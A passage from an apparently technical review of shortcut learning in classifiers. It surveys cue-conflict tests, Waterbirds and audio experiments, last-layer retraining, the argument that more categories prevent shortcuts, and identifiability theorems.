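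Suppose the classifier's output is the log-odds of X (the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of X). Spanish adds 3 and English subtracts 3, code adds 1 and prose subtracts 1, and a constant lean towards X adds 4. The output is 6 for Spanish prose and 2 for English code, so the classifier answers X to both. It appears to follow language on the first item and type of text on the second. Since English counts against X, reversing the sign of the second output shows how strongly the classifier favours the answer that language indicates. The two values are then 6 and −2. Their average is 2, which is the language weight of 3 minus the text-type weight of 1, because the lean cancels out.

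The same average would result if language had a weight of 10 and type of text a weight of 8. Cue conflict can therefore show which feature has more influence without showing how much influence the other has. The calculation also assumes that the output is the sum of the two features' contributions. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found this to be a good approximation on Waterbirds, where a network's output was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird and for the background.

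A 2026 experiment used 1,326 contests of this kind to test Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. The contests covered 663 pairs of text features, drawn from a set of 37 that included language, tone, use of metaphor and whether a passage makes a false claim. Each pair appeared in both possible combinations, such as Spanish code against English prose and English code against Spanish prose. Both features always predicted the training labels perfectly, so differences in predictivity could not decide the winner, and the contests in effect measured availability.

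One rating per feature, similar to a chess rating, predicted most of the results. Ratings calculated without a given pair of features correctly predicted which of the two the classifier would rely on in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuning, which updates the whole model. They did so in 96.5% of cases for a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity without changing the model. Language and leetspeak (writing with digits in place of letters) were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect them could easily learn a different feature instead.

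The ratings for fine-tuning and for probes were only weakly correlated, which supports treating availability as a property of a feature and a learner together. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made the fine-tuned model rely on it more, but hardly affected the probe.

The model relied on mood when it was trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, but on confidence when it was trained to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones. The features and their relative predictivity were the same in both tasks, so a single rating for each feature can't explain both results. The experimenter found no conclusive explanation.

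These findings are provisional. Language models wrote and labelled the passages, and AI agents did most of the experimental work, with no human reviewing the code in detail. The experimenter thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong, but gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being right.

### Training with and without an incidental sound

Another approach is to train two classifiers, one on data that contains the suspected shortcut and one on data that doesn't. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, did this with recordings of applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. In one version of the applause data, every applause clip also contained laughter, while the clean version had applause clips without it. The clips in the other four categories were the same in both versions. The researchers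 made similar pairs of datasets for those categories, each with its own incidental sound.

Each classifier's score was the average of two percentages, the share of target clips it recognised and the share of other clips it rejected. In four of the five cases, training and testing with the incidental sound gave a higher score than training and testing without it. For cars, the score was 89.7% with the sound and 80.7% without it. Someone comparing same-source scores would therefore have preferred the classifier trained on contaminated data.

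The table shows how many percentage points the score fell when the target clips in the test no longer contained the sound. A negative number means the score rose.

| Target and incidental sound | Fall after training with the sound | Fall after clean training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 7.5 | −9.8 | 17.3 |
| Dog, clock | −0.6 | −3.5 | 2.9 |
| Bird, wind | 17.6 | 8.3 | 9.3 |
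| Car, male speech | 13.0 | 0.6 | 12.4 |
| Liquid, female speech | 26.8 | 0.0 | 26.8 |

Bolaños and colleagues use the first column of numbers to decide whether a classifier learned the shortcut. By that measure, four did, and the dog classifier did not. But the test clips with and without the sound are different recordings, so one set may be easier. The clean classifiers provide a check on this. Their results suggest that nearly half of the fall for birds came from the choice of clips, and that the fall for applause understates the effect of laughter. With only 50 test clips per category, the remaining 9 points for birds could be due to chance.

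Only the liquid clips differed between the two tests, so they account for the whole 26.8-point fall in the averaged score. The share of liquid clips that the classifier recognised must have fallen by about 54 points. Although the classifier had five categories to distinguish, a voice was enough for it to identify one of them.

### Removing one feature

A tester can remove the background instead of making it misleading. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of photographs. They tested these networks on the usual pictures and on birds against plain grey. They also trained one network only on birds against grey.

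| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, usual pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network that never saw a mismatched background in training recognised birds well against grey, but did very badly when the bird and background didn't match. Removing the background can show that a network is able to use the core feature, but not that it will do so when the shortcut is present, so a good score on the grey pictures would be misleading.

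The last row complicates the usual interpretation of Waterbirds results. A network trained only on grey backgrounds could not have learned from this dataset that water goes with waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy on the usual pictures was still only 75.2%, about the same as that of the network trained with a 95% match. Unfamiliar backgrounds can apparently lower accuracy as much as a learned shortcut does, so a low score alone doesn't show which is the cause.

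Removing part of an image also creates a new kind of image. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a similar test on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, replacing the top digit (a 0 or a 1) with black. They point out that a black area resembles a 1 more than a 0, since a 1 usually has fewer white pixels. A network could therefore keep using the top half of the image after the digit was removed.

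### What a network represents and what its output uses

A network can contain information that has little influence on its answers. The earlier layers of an image classifier turn a picture into a list of numbers, and the last layer produces an output from a weighted sum of these numbers. A classifier may answer poorly because the list lacks the core feature or because the last layer gives it too little weight.

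Last-layer retraining can help distinguish these cases. Kirichenko and colleagues first trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with one fitted on an equal number of held-out photographs from each of the four groups. They left the rest of the network unchanged. On Waterbirds, each fit used only about 530 photographs. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

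The earlier layers therefore represented the birds well enough to classify them, and much of the problem was in how the last layer weighted that information. The network had already trained on ImageNet, so it may have learned about birds there rather than from Waterbirds.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on the images with a digit on top. The lower half contained the core feature, which was another digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle. When the top digit always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new last layer could still recover the other digit or the clothing accurately, but not the vehicle, which was a much harder feature than the shortcut. When the top digit matched in only 95% or 99% of training images, the new layer recovered even the vehicle almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut.

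This narrows the finding by Shah and colleagues that networks ignore complex features. Those features didn't affect their networks' answers, but answers are limited evidence about what the earlier layers contain. The failure with vehicles is also what gradient starvation would predict for a shortcut without exceptions.

Le and colleagues reproduced the improvement on Waterbirds but found problems with photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, but none of the malignant ones did. To test the network on the missing combination, they pasted patches into photographs of malignant lesions. Refitting the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without patches, the group they treated as the worst, from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy on benign lesions without patches from 94.3% to 77.7%.

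The patch may have had little to do with the original weakness. Before refitting, the network recognised 64.4% of malignant lesions without a patch and 65.0% of those with one. If it had relied on the patch to classify lesions as benign, adding one should have lowered that percentage. Only 12% of the training photographs showed malignant lesions, so the network may instead have classified too few lesions as malignant in general. Refitting on balanced data would correct that.

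After refitting, the classifier recognised 98.6% of malignant lesions with a pasted patch and 85.8% of those without one. The balanced data also contained pasted patches, so the new layer may have learned to recognise the pasting, which would be a new shortcut. Worst-group accuracy still improved.

Le and colleagues also looked at which parts of an image activated individual units of the network. Some units responded to the lesion and others to the patch, and the last layer can keep the first kind and drop the second. A third kind responded to the lesion unless the image also contained a patch, in which case it responded to the patch. The last layer can only give such a unit more or less weight, so it can't separate the two features. The researchers warn that the activation maps they used may be inaccurate.

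### Correlations nobody thought to break

Testing a classifier on a balanced set of waterbirds and landbirds can show whether it relies on the background, but not whether it relies on an unnoticed difference in lighting. Retraining has the same limit because it balances only the groups that someone has labelled.

One response is to look for shortcuts without naming them in advance. Bolaños and colleagues silenced parts of each recording to find the moments that most affected the classifier's decision. Several audio-language models described those moments, and another language model picked out descriptions that recurred within a category. The method identified laughter and speech as shortcuts in three of the four cases where the researchers judged that a classifier had learned one. For birds, it produced only "continuous sound", and a person would have to listen to the clips to recognise the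 sound as wind. It also described some applause as an explosion, so people need to check the possible shortcuts it lists.

Another response is to test a classifier on shifts in data that occur in real use. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets for this purpose. Some test a classifier on places or sources absent from training. A tumour detector is trained on tissue slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another, where staining may differ. Other datasets are scored by the worst result among groups that were present in training. In one, a network learns to sort satellite images taken before 2013 into 62 types of building or land use, and is tested on images from 2016 onwards. In the paper's example, accuracy is 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

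Koh and colleagues argue that artificial shifts are useful for controlled experiments but can't replace these tests, because robustness to one kind of shift may not carry over to another. They cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on real satellite images.

Real shifts can include changes that no designer anticipated, but they make the cause of a failure harder to identify. The satellite dataset has far fewer training images from Africa than from the Americas, so the lower accuracy there may reflect a shortage of examples, different buildings or a shortcut. Koh and colleagues also chose datasets in which the shift substantially reduced performance and left out others in which it did not. WILDS therefore can't be used to estimate how often classifiers fail in new settings.

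## The argument that more categories rule out shortcuts

All these tests examine a classifier after training, and the more specific ones require someone to suspect a feature first. A training method that prevented shortcuts would also prevent those nobody has thought of. Jensen and Altschul (2015), in *Two perils of binary categorization*, propose training on more categories.

Psychologists who study animals often conclude that a pigeon or a monkey has learned a concept when it sorts pictures into two categories better than chance. Sceptics reply that it may have used something simpler. Jensen and Altschul argue that results from two categories are the weakest possible evidence in this dispute, because of one problem with training and another with testing.

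### The tailor-made classifier

Jensen and Altschul chose the term "tailor-made classifier" because such a classifier fits only the discrimination task it was trained on, as a tailored suit fits only one customer. Their extreme example is Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues.

Experimenters often try to prevent this by removing colour from the pictures, matching their brightness or adding noise. This helps show which features a learner can use, but nobody has a complete list of features to remove. Jensen and Altschul mention T-shaped junctions between edges, repeated patterns, the presence of green and looking like food. If any one feature remains consistent enough, the learner may rely on it alone. Testing with new pictures from the same two categories doesn't rule out a shortcut either, for the same reason that an i.i.d. test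 doesn't.

They advise training more categories in parallel. They argue that the kind of trick that may separate faces from houses is harder to find with three categories and harder still with four. They call training on more than two categories essential for being sure that a learner has general knowledge, and the best defence against a tailor-made classifier, but they don't claim that it always prevents one from developing.

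### The lucky guess

Guessing inflates test scores when there are only two answers. Suppose an animal knows the answer on 40% of trials and guesses on the other 60%. It gets half of its guesses right, which adds 30 percentage points, so it scores 70%. Guessing may even suit the animal, because always choosing the picture on the left earns a reward on half the trials with no effort.

With four possible answers, the chance level is 25%, and the same animal would score 55%, with only 15 percentage points of that coming from luck. Jensen and Altschul recommend harder tests than this, showing n pictures at once, one from each of n categories, and rewarding the animal only if it identifies them all. A random response succeeds with probability 1/n!, which is 1 in 2 for two pictures, 1 in 24 for four and 1 in 120 for five. One suitable procedure is the simultaneous chain, in which the animal must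 select the pictures in a particular order. Both researchers later used it with monkeys.

More answer choices on the test make the score a better measure of what the animal knows, but they don't change what it learned in training. An animal that reliably tells houses from faces by their T-shaped junctions could score 100% without guessing. Only training on more categories could prevent that shortcut.

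### The argument in steps

Jensen and Altschul make their case for more training categories in a few sentences. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. Any feature that separates two categories solves a binary task.
2. A feature that separates one pair of categories rarely separates every pair in a larger set.
3. The learner can't cheaply combine many such features.
4. The rules that still work are therefore closer to the intended concept.

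The premise about binary tasks is true almost by definition. A yes-or-no feature has only two values, so it can separate two categories but not three. If a training set contains cows, sheep and camels, with the cows and sheep on grass, a classifier can't use the background to distinguish cows from sheep.

However, a feature that can't solve a task alone may still improve accuracy. With four equally common categories, guessing gives an accuracy of 25%, and a yes-or-no feature can raise this to 50%. Training therefore still rewards the network for using such a feature. A feature may also be enough to identify one category, as the voices were for the liquid recordings of Bolaños and colleagues.

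### How often one feature separates every pair

Suppose that each category of animal has a typical background, which is equally likely to be grass, sand, water or snow, and that the categories' backgrounds are independent. Two categories have different backgrounds with probability 75%. If they do, a third category differs from both with probability 50%, so the background separates all three with probability 37.5%. For four categories the probability is 9.4%, and for five it is zero because there are only four backgrounds.

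Adding more features of the same kind, such as four types of lighting or four camera angles, increases the number of possible combinations of values. Two features have 16 combinations, three have 64 and five have 1,024. The table gives the probability that every category has its own combination.

| Features used together | 2 categories | 3 categories | 4 categories | 5 categories | 10 categories |
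|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 37.5% | 9.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 94% | 82% | 67% | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 98% | 95% | 91% | 85% | 48% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 96% |

The top row supports Jensen and Altschul, since a single feature quickly becomes inadequate as categories are added. But three features together are more likely to separate four categories than one feature is to separate two, so the argument depends heavily on whether the learner can combine features.

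The top row also applies only to a feature chosen in advance, whereas a learner can use any feature that works. Among 20 independent features with four values each, the chance that at least one separates all four categories is 86%. Having many possible features therefore makes training risky with four categories, as it does with two. With five categories, none of these 20 features could separate them all on its own.

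Some features have many more than four values. If each category's pictures come from a different website, and every site adds its own watermark, the watermark separates any number of categories. Dagaev and colleagues created the same kind of shortcut by giving each of 200 categories its own artistic style.

Which categories the trainer adds also matters. If the existing categories are cows on grass and camels on sand, adding penguins on ice still lets the classifier identify each animal by its background. Adding sheep on grass prevents this, because cows and sheep then share a background. To eliminate a shortcut, a trainer should therefore add categories that share the incidental feature with existing ones, which again requires suspecting the shortcut first.

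### Combining features is easy for a network

Suppose that background and lighting together separate four categories, although neither does so alone. Each category gets one point if the background matches its typical background, and one point if the lighting matches its typical lighting. For a typical picture, the correct category gets two points and every other category gets at most one, because no two categories share both values. This score is a weighted sum, which the last layer of a network computes anyway, so once the network can detect the two features, combining them takes almost no extra computation.

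This method needs few additional features as the number of categories grows. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, which in the best case is enough to distinguish 1,000 categories. If each category's values are random, there is a 62% chance that 20 such features give all 1,000 categories different combinations.

Each category may also have its own shortcut. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) found that a network often recognised the tench, a fish, by the fingers of the person holding it. A network can in principle learn 1,000 shortcuts for 1,000 categories, but it has to learn each one separately, whereas it can reuse what it learns about shape across categories.

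An invented example illustrates this comparison, using the description lengths from Marty and colleagues' theory. Each category's giveaway takes 100 bits to describe, while a general method for recognising shapes takes 10,000 bits, plus 50 bits for each category's shape. The shape method has the shorter total description only when there are more than 200 categories. With 1,000 categories, it takes 60,000 bits and the giveaways take 100,000, so more categories do favour the core feature in this case.

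But if 20 incidental yes-or-no features separate the 1,000 categories, describing those features once takes 2,000 bits, and listing each category's combination takes 20 bits per category. The total is 22,000 bits, much less than for shape. So adding categories increases the bits needed for separate giveaways relative to shape, but may do little against a small set of reusable incidental features. Different invented bit counts would change the totals, and the comparison ignores errors, which could favour shape if counted.

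The premise about combining features is more plausible for a learner with limited memory or attention. Jensen and Altschul built such a limit into their simulation.

### The simulation

The researchers used a bag-of-features classifier, which groups small local features of images into clusters and describes each image by how often each cluster occurs, ignoring where in the image it occurs. They limited the classifier to 100 clusters to represent a cognitive limit. They took 9,665 images in 102 categories from the Caltech-101 collection and used half for training and half for testing. They trained the classifier on the two largest categories, then on the three largest, and so on up to ten.

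Accuracy stayed above 85% for aeroplanes, leopards and one set of faces. For "background" images, it was 90% with three categories but fell steadily as the researchers added more categories. Jensen and Altschul suggest that background images have no consistent features of their own, so the classifier could identify them only by elimination, which became harder as the number of alternatives grew.

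The result shows that a test with few categories can hide weak knowledge, but not that training with more categories replaces shortcuts with core features. Jensen and Altschul say the classifier's criteria became more general because the same 100 clusters had to serve more categories, but they didn't test which features it used. The training and test images came from the same collection, so recognising aeroplanes by the sky could have worked as well with ten categories as with two.

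Ponce et al. (2006) had already warned that most objects in this collection are roughly centred and fill most of the picture, and that some algorithms may exploit this and then fail on less tidy images.

The fall in accuracy also has other possible causes. A classifier with ten categories has more ways to be wrong than one with three, even if it has learned just as much about background images. It also has fewer clusters per category.

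In the other half of the simulation, Jensen and Altschul retrained the classifier on all 102 categories and tested it on several pictures at once. In the two-picture test, it reached 72% on its ten worst categories with the help of guessing. A classifier may reach such a score even if it recognises few pictures. Suppose it recognises each picture with probability p and otherwise has no information about it. If it recognises either picture, it can place the other by elimination. It fails only if it recognises neither and also guesses wrongly, which has a probability of (1 − p)²/2. It would therefore score 72% with a p of only about 25%. With four pictures, the same classifier would score about 24%, which makes its weakness much easier to see.

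### Harder tasks have fewer solutions

The argument for more categories is a special case of the contravariance principle proposed by Cao and Yamins (2021). The principle holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two systems that solve a hard task are more likely to be similar. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* uses it to explain why a neural network trained to recognise objects might come to resemble a brain.

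The thought experiment compares telling two simple shapes apart on plain grey backgrounds with sorting ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Far more networks can do the first than the second. But the photographs also vary in viewpoint, lighting and scenery, and this variation, rather than the number of categories, could account for much of the difficulty.

Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A can also solve B. A classifier that correctly sorts ten kinds of animal can also solve each of the 45 binary tasks that pair two of them, by choosing whichever of the two categories gets the higher score. By this definition, the ten-way task is harder than any of the 45.

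*Omni-Mol* (2025), a paper about a neural network for chemistry, puts the same idea in set notation. If F₁ is the set of rules that solve one task and F₂ the set that solve another, the rules that solve both are the intersection F₁ ∩ F₂. Adding a third task gives F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ F₃, which can't be larger. It stays the same size, however, if every rule that solves the first two tasks also solves the third.

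Cao and Yamins call their principle a tautology and don't claim that any task has a unique solution. The principle is useful as a guide to research. Experimenters often simplify a task to make it easier to study, but a simplified task may have many unrelated solutions, so Cao and Yamins recommend starting with the difficult, realistic task. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) have since developed a formal version of the principle in *Contravariance Theory*.

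Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to modern AI models in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Their multitask scaling hypothesis is that fewer representations (ways of encoding inputs internally) are adequate for many tasks than for a few, so models trained on more tasks should become more alike. They also argue that the representations in this smaller set generalise better, but that doesn't follow from there being fewer of them.

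"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to each other. But the models also differed in design, training method and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tasks.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, ran a more controlled experiment. He trained networks to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The networks received identification numbers for the cities but never their coordinates. Park then compared networks that had no tasks in common, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Networks trained on two or three tasks had more similar representations than networks trained on one, with scores levelling off at about 0.85 in most of the layers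 he examined.

This is good evidence that adding tasks can make networks more alike, but another experiment shows a limit. Park took a network that had learned all seven of his tasks and trained it further on questions involving 100 invented cities. When these questions were all about distance, the network learned to use the new cities for that task but not for the other six. Learning seven tasks about the same map had not given the network a single map that it could update for all of them.

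### Fewer solutions need not be better ones

The main objection to the argument is that the smaller set of solutions may not include the intended one, and training may arrive at a different one even if it does. Suppose ten rules solve a binary task, one of them intended, and adding categories rules out eight of the nine shortcuts. If training selected a rule at random, the chance of getting the intended one would rise from 10% to 50%. But if training always arrives at the easiest rule, and that is the remaining shortcut, the chance stays at zero.

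An example with four kinds of animal shows how a shortcut can survive:

| Animal | Usual background | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | Grass | Smooth |
| Sheep | Grass | Woolly |
| Gazelle | Sand | Smooth |
| Camel | Sand | Woolly |

The extra categories have eliminated the original shortcut, because the background alone can no longer identify a cow. But a network can still solve the task by combining background with coat. Given an image of a cow on a beach, it detects sand and a smooth coat and outputs "gazelle". The coat may be part of the intended concept, but the network makes the same kind of mistake as before, because adding sheep and gazelles gave it no examples of cows on sand.

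Extra categories can even rule out the intended solution. Suppose a trainer divides the cows into two categories by farm, and the two herds look the same. A rule based on the animal's shape, which is what the trainer originally wanted, can't separate the herds, so any rule that solves the new task has to use something else, such as the scenery.

Huh and colleagues argue that a larger training set should improve generalisation partly because it covers more of reality, so a model that does well on the set should also do well on reality. This is plausible if the larger set includes photographs of cows on beaches. But the improvement would then come from the variety of the examples, and a trainer could add those photographs without adding a category.

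They also expect larger networks to become more alike because deep networks tend to learn simple solutions, and they propose that this tendency strengthens with size. Shah and colleagues studied a similar tendency, simplicity bias, and found that it favoured shortcuts. Simplicity bias could therefore lead different networks to learn the same shortcut, so their similarity is not evidence that they have learned the intended concept.

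Huh and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. Their argument applies only to systems that have to do well on many tasks, and they say that shortcuts may be efficient for a special purpose. The similarity they measured between language models and image models increased with performance but reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1.

An experiment with mathematical tasks suggests that the choice of tasks can matter more than their number. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on 1 to 16 tasks involving whole numbers. They then used linear probes to measure how well the networks' internal activity predicted the answers to tasks left out of training. For transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the probes explained 20% of the variation with one training task and 37% with 16.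 A simpler type of network showed no such trend. In a parallel experiment on ways of ordering a list, the share explained rose from 21% to 30%, but it was already 21.5% for an untrained network.

Meng and colleagues also gave the transformers 20 examples of a new task, finding the number before a given one. Transformers that had trained on four tasks then got 0.3% of answers right, and those that had trained on eight got 72%. Only the set of eight included finding the number after a given one, and without that task, accuracy fell to 17%.

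Transformers trained on all 16 tasks, including the closely related one, reached only 21%. They had trained less on each task, but doubling their training raised the figure only to 36%, half the figure for transformers trained on eight tasks.

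## What is proved about training on many categories or tasks

Several theorems give the number and kind of categories or tasks that are enough to determine what a network's internal activity represents. These theorems assume idealised networks and data.

Most of these theorems treat each example as generated from a few hidden quantities, called latent variables. For a photograph of an animal, these might be the animal's shape, the light and the colour of the ground. A generator g turns the latent variables z into the picture x = g(z). The network receives only x. Its encoder f, which is every layer except the last, turns x into a list of numbers f(x).

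The latent variables are identifiable if every network that reaches the lowest possible training loss recovers them, up to some simple transformation. Recovery "up to a linear transformation" means that each latent variable is a weighted sum of the numbers in f(x). Recovery "up to permutation and scaling" is stronger, and means that each number in f(x) is a single latent variable, though the order and units may differ.

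### Two latent variables and one label

Suppose photographs of cows and camels have two latent variables, a shape score s (higher for a more cow-like animal) and the ground's greenness b. In the training data, the log-odds of "cow" are 2s + b. Greenness has a weight because, in these photographs, it helps predict the label even when the shape score is known. With unlimited data, the logistic loss is lowest when the network's output equals these log-odds.

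| Photograph | Shape s | Greenness b | Log-odds of "cow", 2s + b | Log-odds of "farm", s + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A network that learns only the cow label can reduce all three photographs to the number 3, which means a 95% probability of "cow". Distinguishing them wouldn't lower its loss. Training on this label fixes only the combination 2s + b, so the encoder may keep or discard any other information about s and b.

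A second label could record whether the photograph was taken on a farm, with log-odds s + b. The best network then has to output both log-odds, which together determine s and b. Subtracting the second output from the first gives s, and subtracting the first from twice the second gives b. The second label would add nothing if its log-odds were a fixed multiple of the first label's, such as 4s + 2b, which is always twice the first.

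The extra label doesn't change the first output. For a cow on sand with s = 1 and b = −3, the log-odds of "cow" are −1, a probability of 27%. The best network for this data therefore misclassifies the cow as a camel whether it has learned one label or two, even though with two labels it must have recovered the animal's shape.

### As many tasks as latent variables

Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*, proved a general version for d latent variables and k tasks. For tasks with binary labels, they assume that:

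- the latent variables are independent of each other, have finite variance, and do not follow a normal distribution (bell curve);
- each picture corresponds to exactly one setting of the latent variables;
- the log-odds of each task's label are a weighted sum of the latent variables, so that all the log-odds together are Γz, where Γ is the matrix of weights;
- there are as many tasks as latent variables (k = d), and no task's weights are a combination of the others';
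- the network can represent the true solution, and its encoder has to produce numbers that are independent of each other.

Under these assumptions, any network that minimises the loss recovers the latent variables up to permutation and scaling.

The proof begins like the example. If Θ is the matrix of weights in the last layer, the best network satisfies Θf(x) = Γz, so f(x) = Θ⁻¹Γz. Each number in f(x) is therefore a weighted sum of latent variables. The proof then uses a theorem by Darmois (1953), which implies that two independent sums can share an independent latent variable only if that variable is normally distributed. None of the latent variables is normally distributed, so each appears in only one of the encoder's numbers.

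For instance, suppose s and b are independent coin flips that equal +1 or −1. If s + b is 2, then s − b must be 0, so the sum and the difference aren't independent, and an encoder that produced them would violate the constraint. If s and b were instead independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the sum and the difference would be independent, and the constraint could not rule them out.

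Ahuja and colleagues also proved that one task can be enough, under much stronger assumptions. The latent variables must all have the same distribution once each is scaled by its weight in the label. The logarithm of that distribution's density must be a polynomial, whose required degree grows with the number of variables. The proof also restricts which encoders the network can learn. They acknowledge that these assumptions are strong.

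Both theorems allow an incidental variable to have its own weight in the label, as greenness does above, and the best output then uses that variable. But both assume that the incidental variable is uncorrelated with the core feature. If people usually photograph cows on grass, shape and greenness are correlated, so the theorems don't apply.

Requiring independence could even be harmful in that case. Suppose s and b each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An encoder that produced s and b themselves would violate the constraint. An encoder that produced b and s − 0.9b would come closer to satisfying it, because those two are uncorrelated, but s − 0.9b would not measure shape alone.

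In experiments, Ahuja and colleagues approximated the constraint by training a network normally and then looking for combinations of its encoder's outputs that were as independent as possible. With numerical labels, this recovered the latent variables much better than ordinary training, even with half as many tasks as variables. With binary labels the improvement was smaller, and with 50 latent variables there was none. The theorems assume that the network reaches the best possible predictor, and Ahuja and colleagues attribute the weaker results to networks that did not.

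### Enough different categories

Those theorems apply when each picture has several labels. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) covers the more usual case, in which each picture has one label, chosen from many categories.

In the model, the latent variables are a point z on the surface of a sphere in d dimensions. Each category c has a centre v_c on the sphere, and its examples scatter around that centre with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where a larger κ means less scatter. All categories are equally common. The generator is continuous and produces a different picture from each point. The encoder is also continuous and outputs d numbers.

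The theorem also requires the centres to be spread out enough that every point in the d-dimensional space is a weighted sum of them, with weights that add up to 1. This takes at least d + 1 categories. For points on a circle (d = 2), any three different centres are enough. For an ordinary sphere (d = 3), four centres can be enough, but no number is enough if they all lie on the equator. More generally, the condition fails if any latent variable has the same value at every centre.

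If all these conditions hold, any network that minimises the cross-entropy loss (the version of the logistic loss for several categories) recovers z up to a linear transformation. The main steps of the proof are:

1. At the lowest loss, the network's probability for each category equals the true probability given z.
2. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities for two categories, c and c′, gives β(w_c − w_c′)·f(x) = κ(v_c − v_c′)·z, where w_c contains the last layer's weights for category c and β is a scaling factor.
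3. With K categories, at most K − 1 of these equations are independent. If the centres are spread out enough, the equations determine all of z, and f(x) must be a linear function of it.

A binary task provides only one equation, as the cow label did. Each further category can add another equation, so training on more categories can constrain a network more.

In simulations with five latent variables and κ = 10, a linear readout of the trained encoder explained 97.5% of the variation in the latent variables with 10 categories and 99.8% with 100. Both category counts are above the minimum of six, so the simulations don't test what happens with too few categories. The scatter within categories had a larger effect than the number of categories. With 100 categories, raising κ to 50, which packs the examples closely around their centres, reduced the explained variation to 65.5%.

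### Recovering the shortcut too

The theorem for many categories permits an incidental variable to track the label, because the centres can differ in background as well as shape. Suppose the latent variables are shape, background and one other, with the cow centre at (0.3, 0.8, 0.52) and the camel centre at (−0.3, −0.8, 0.52). If κ = 10, the log-odds of cow against camel are

10 × (0.6 × shape + 1.6 × background).

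For an animal with the typical shape of a cow and the typical background of a camel, at (0.3, −0.8, 0.52), the log-odds are −11, so the best network gives odds of about 60,000 to 1 that it is a camel. Adding categories may force the encoder to recover all three variables, but it doesn't change these odds, because they depend only on how the cows and camels are distributed.

As with the blurred photographs, a model does better on the data if it uses the background. The theorem guarantees only that the encoder contains the information needed for a better rule.

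The guarantee also holds for almost arbitrary labels. Reizinger and colleagues proved a companion result for training in which each example and its altered copies share a label that no other example has. These labels need not reflect any concept the trainer has in mind, so the guarantee can't depend on that concept, and it applies equally to core and incidental variables.

In an experiment with rendered images, one network learned to sort objects into categories. A linear readout of its encoder then estimated object size with a correlation of 0.99 to the true size, compared with 0.21 for estimates from the raw pixels. Category training can therefore preserve variables other than the category. But if the dataset shows every category at every size, the centres don't differ in object size, so the theorem can't explain why the network kept this information.

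Linear readouts from two networks trained on ImageNet could detect most of 17 human-annotated properties, including shape. Reizinger and colleagues say this suggests that standard training may already mitigate shortcut learning. This is weak evidence, because Kirichenko and colleagues' networks also contained information about the core feature, but their outputs underused that information.

Two of the theorem's assumptions make even its guarantee of recovery doubtful when a shortcut is strong. The theorem assumes that the latent variables are scattered so that every combination of them has some probability in every category, which excludes a dataset in which every cow stands on grass. It also assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss, which may not happen. Under gradient starvation, the gradient for learning the core feature can become very small long before the loss reaches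 its minimum.

### What is left at the end of training

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, which studied networks that keep training on a fixed set of examples after they classify every one correctly. As training continues, the encoder's outputs for examples of the same category converge on their average, the class mean, until the variation within the category is negligible.

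The class means also settle into a regular arrangement, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes as maximally separated, with the last layer's weights aligned to the means. Measured from their common centre, the means of K equally common categories have equal lengths and equal angles between them. Two means are opposite ends of a line, three are the corners of an equilateral triangle and four are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Because the K vectors add up to zero, they span K − 1 dimensions, which is one dimension for a binary task and 999 for a task with 1,000 categories.

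This is an empirical pattern, although researchers have since derived versions of it in simplified models. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that signs of collapse appear before the network has fitted all its training examples and strengthen gradually afterwards.

The theorem of Reizinger and colleagues, in which the encoder keeps differences between examples of the same category, applies to a different situation from collapse, so the two need not conflict. The theorem assumes unlimited data and categories that overlap, so the best probability of "cow" varies from one cow to another. A large network with a fixed training set can fit every label and push all the probabilities towards 0 or 1, and training then does little to preserve those differences. The theorem therefore describes a network less well the more completely it collapses.

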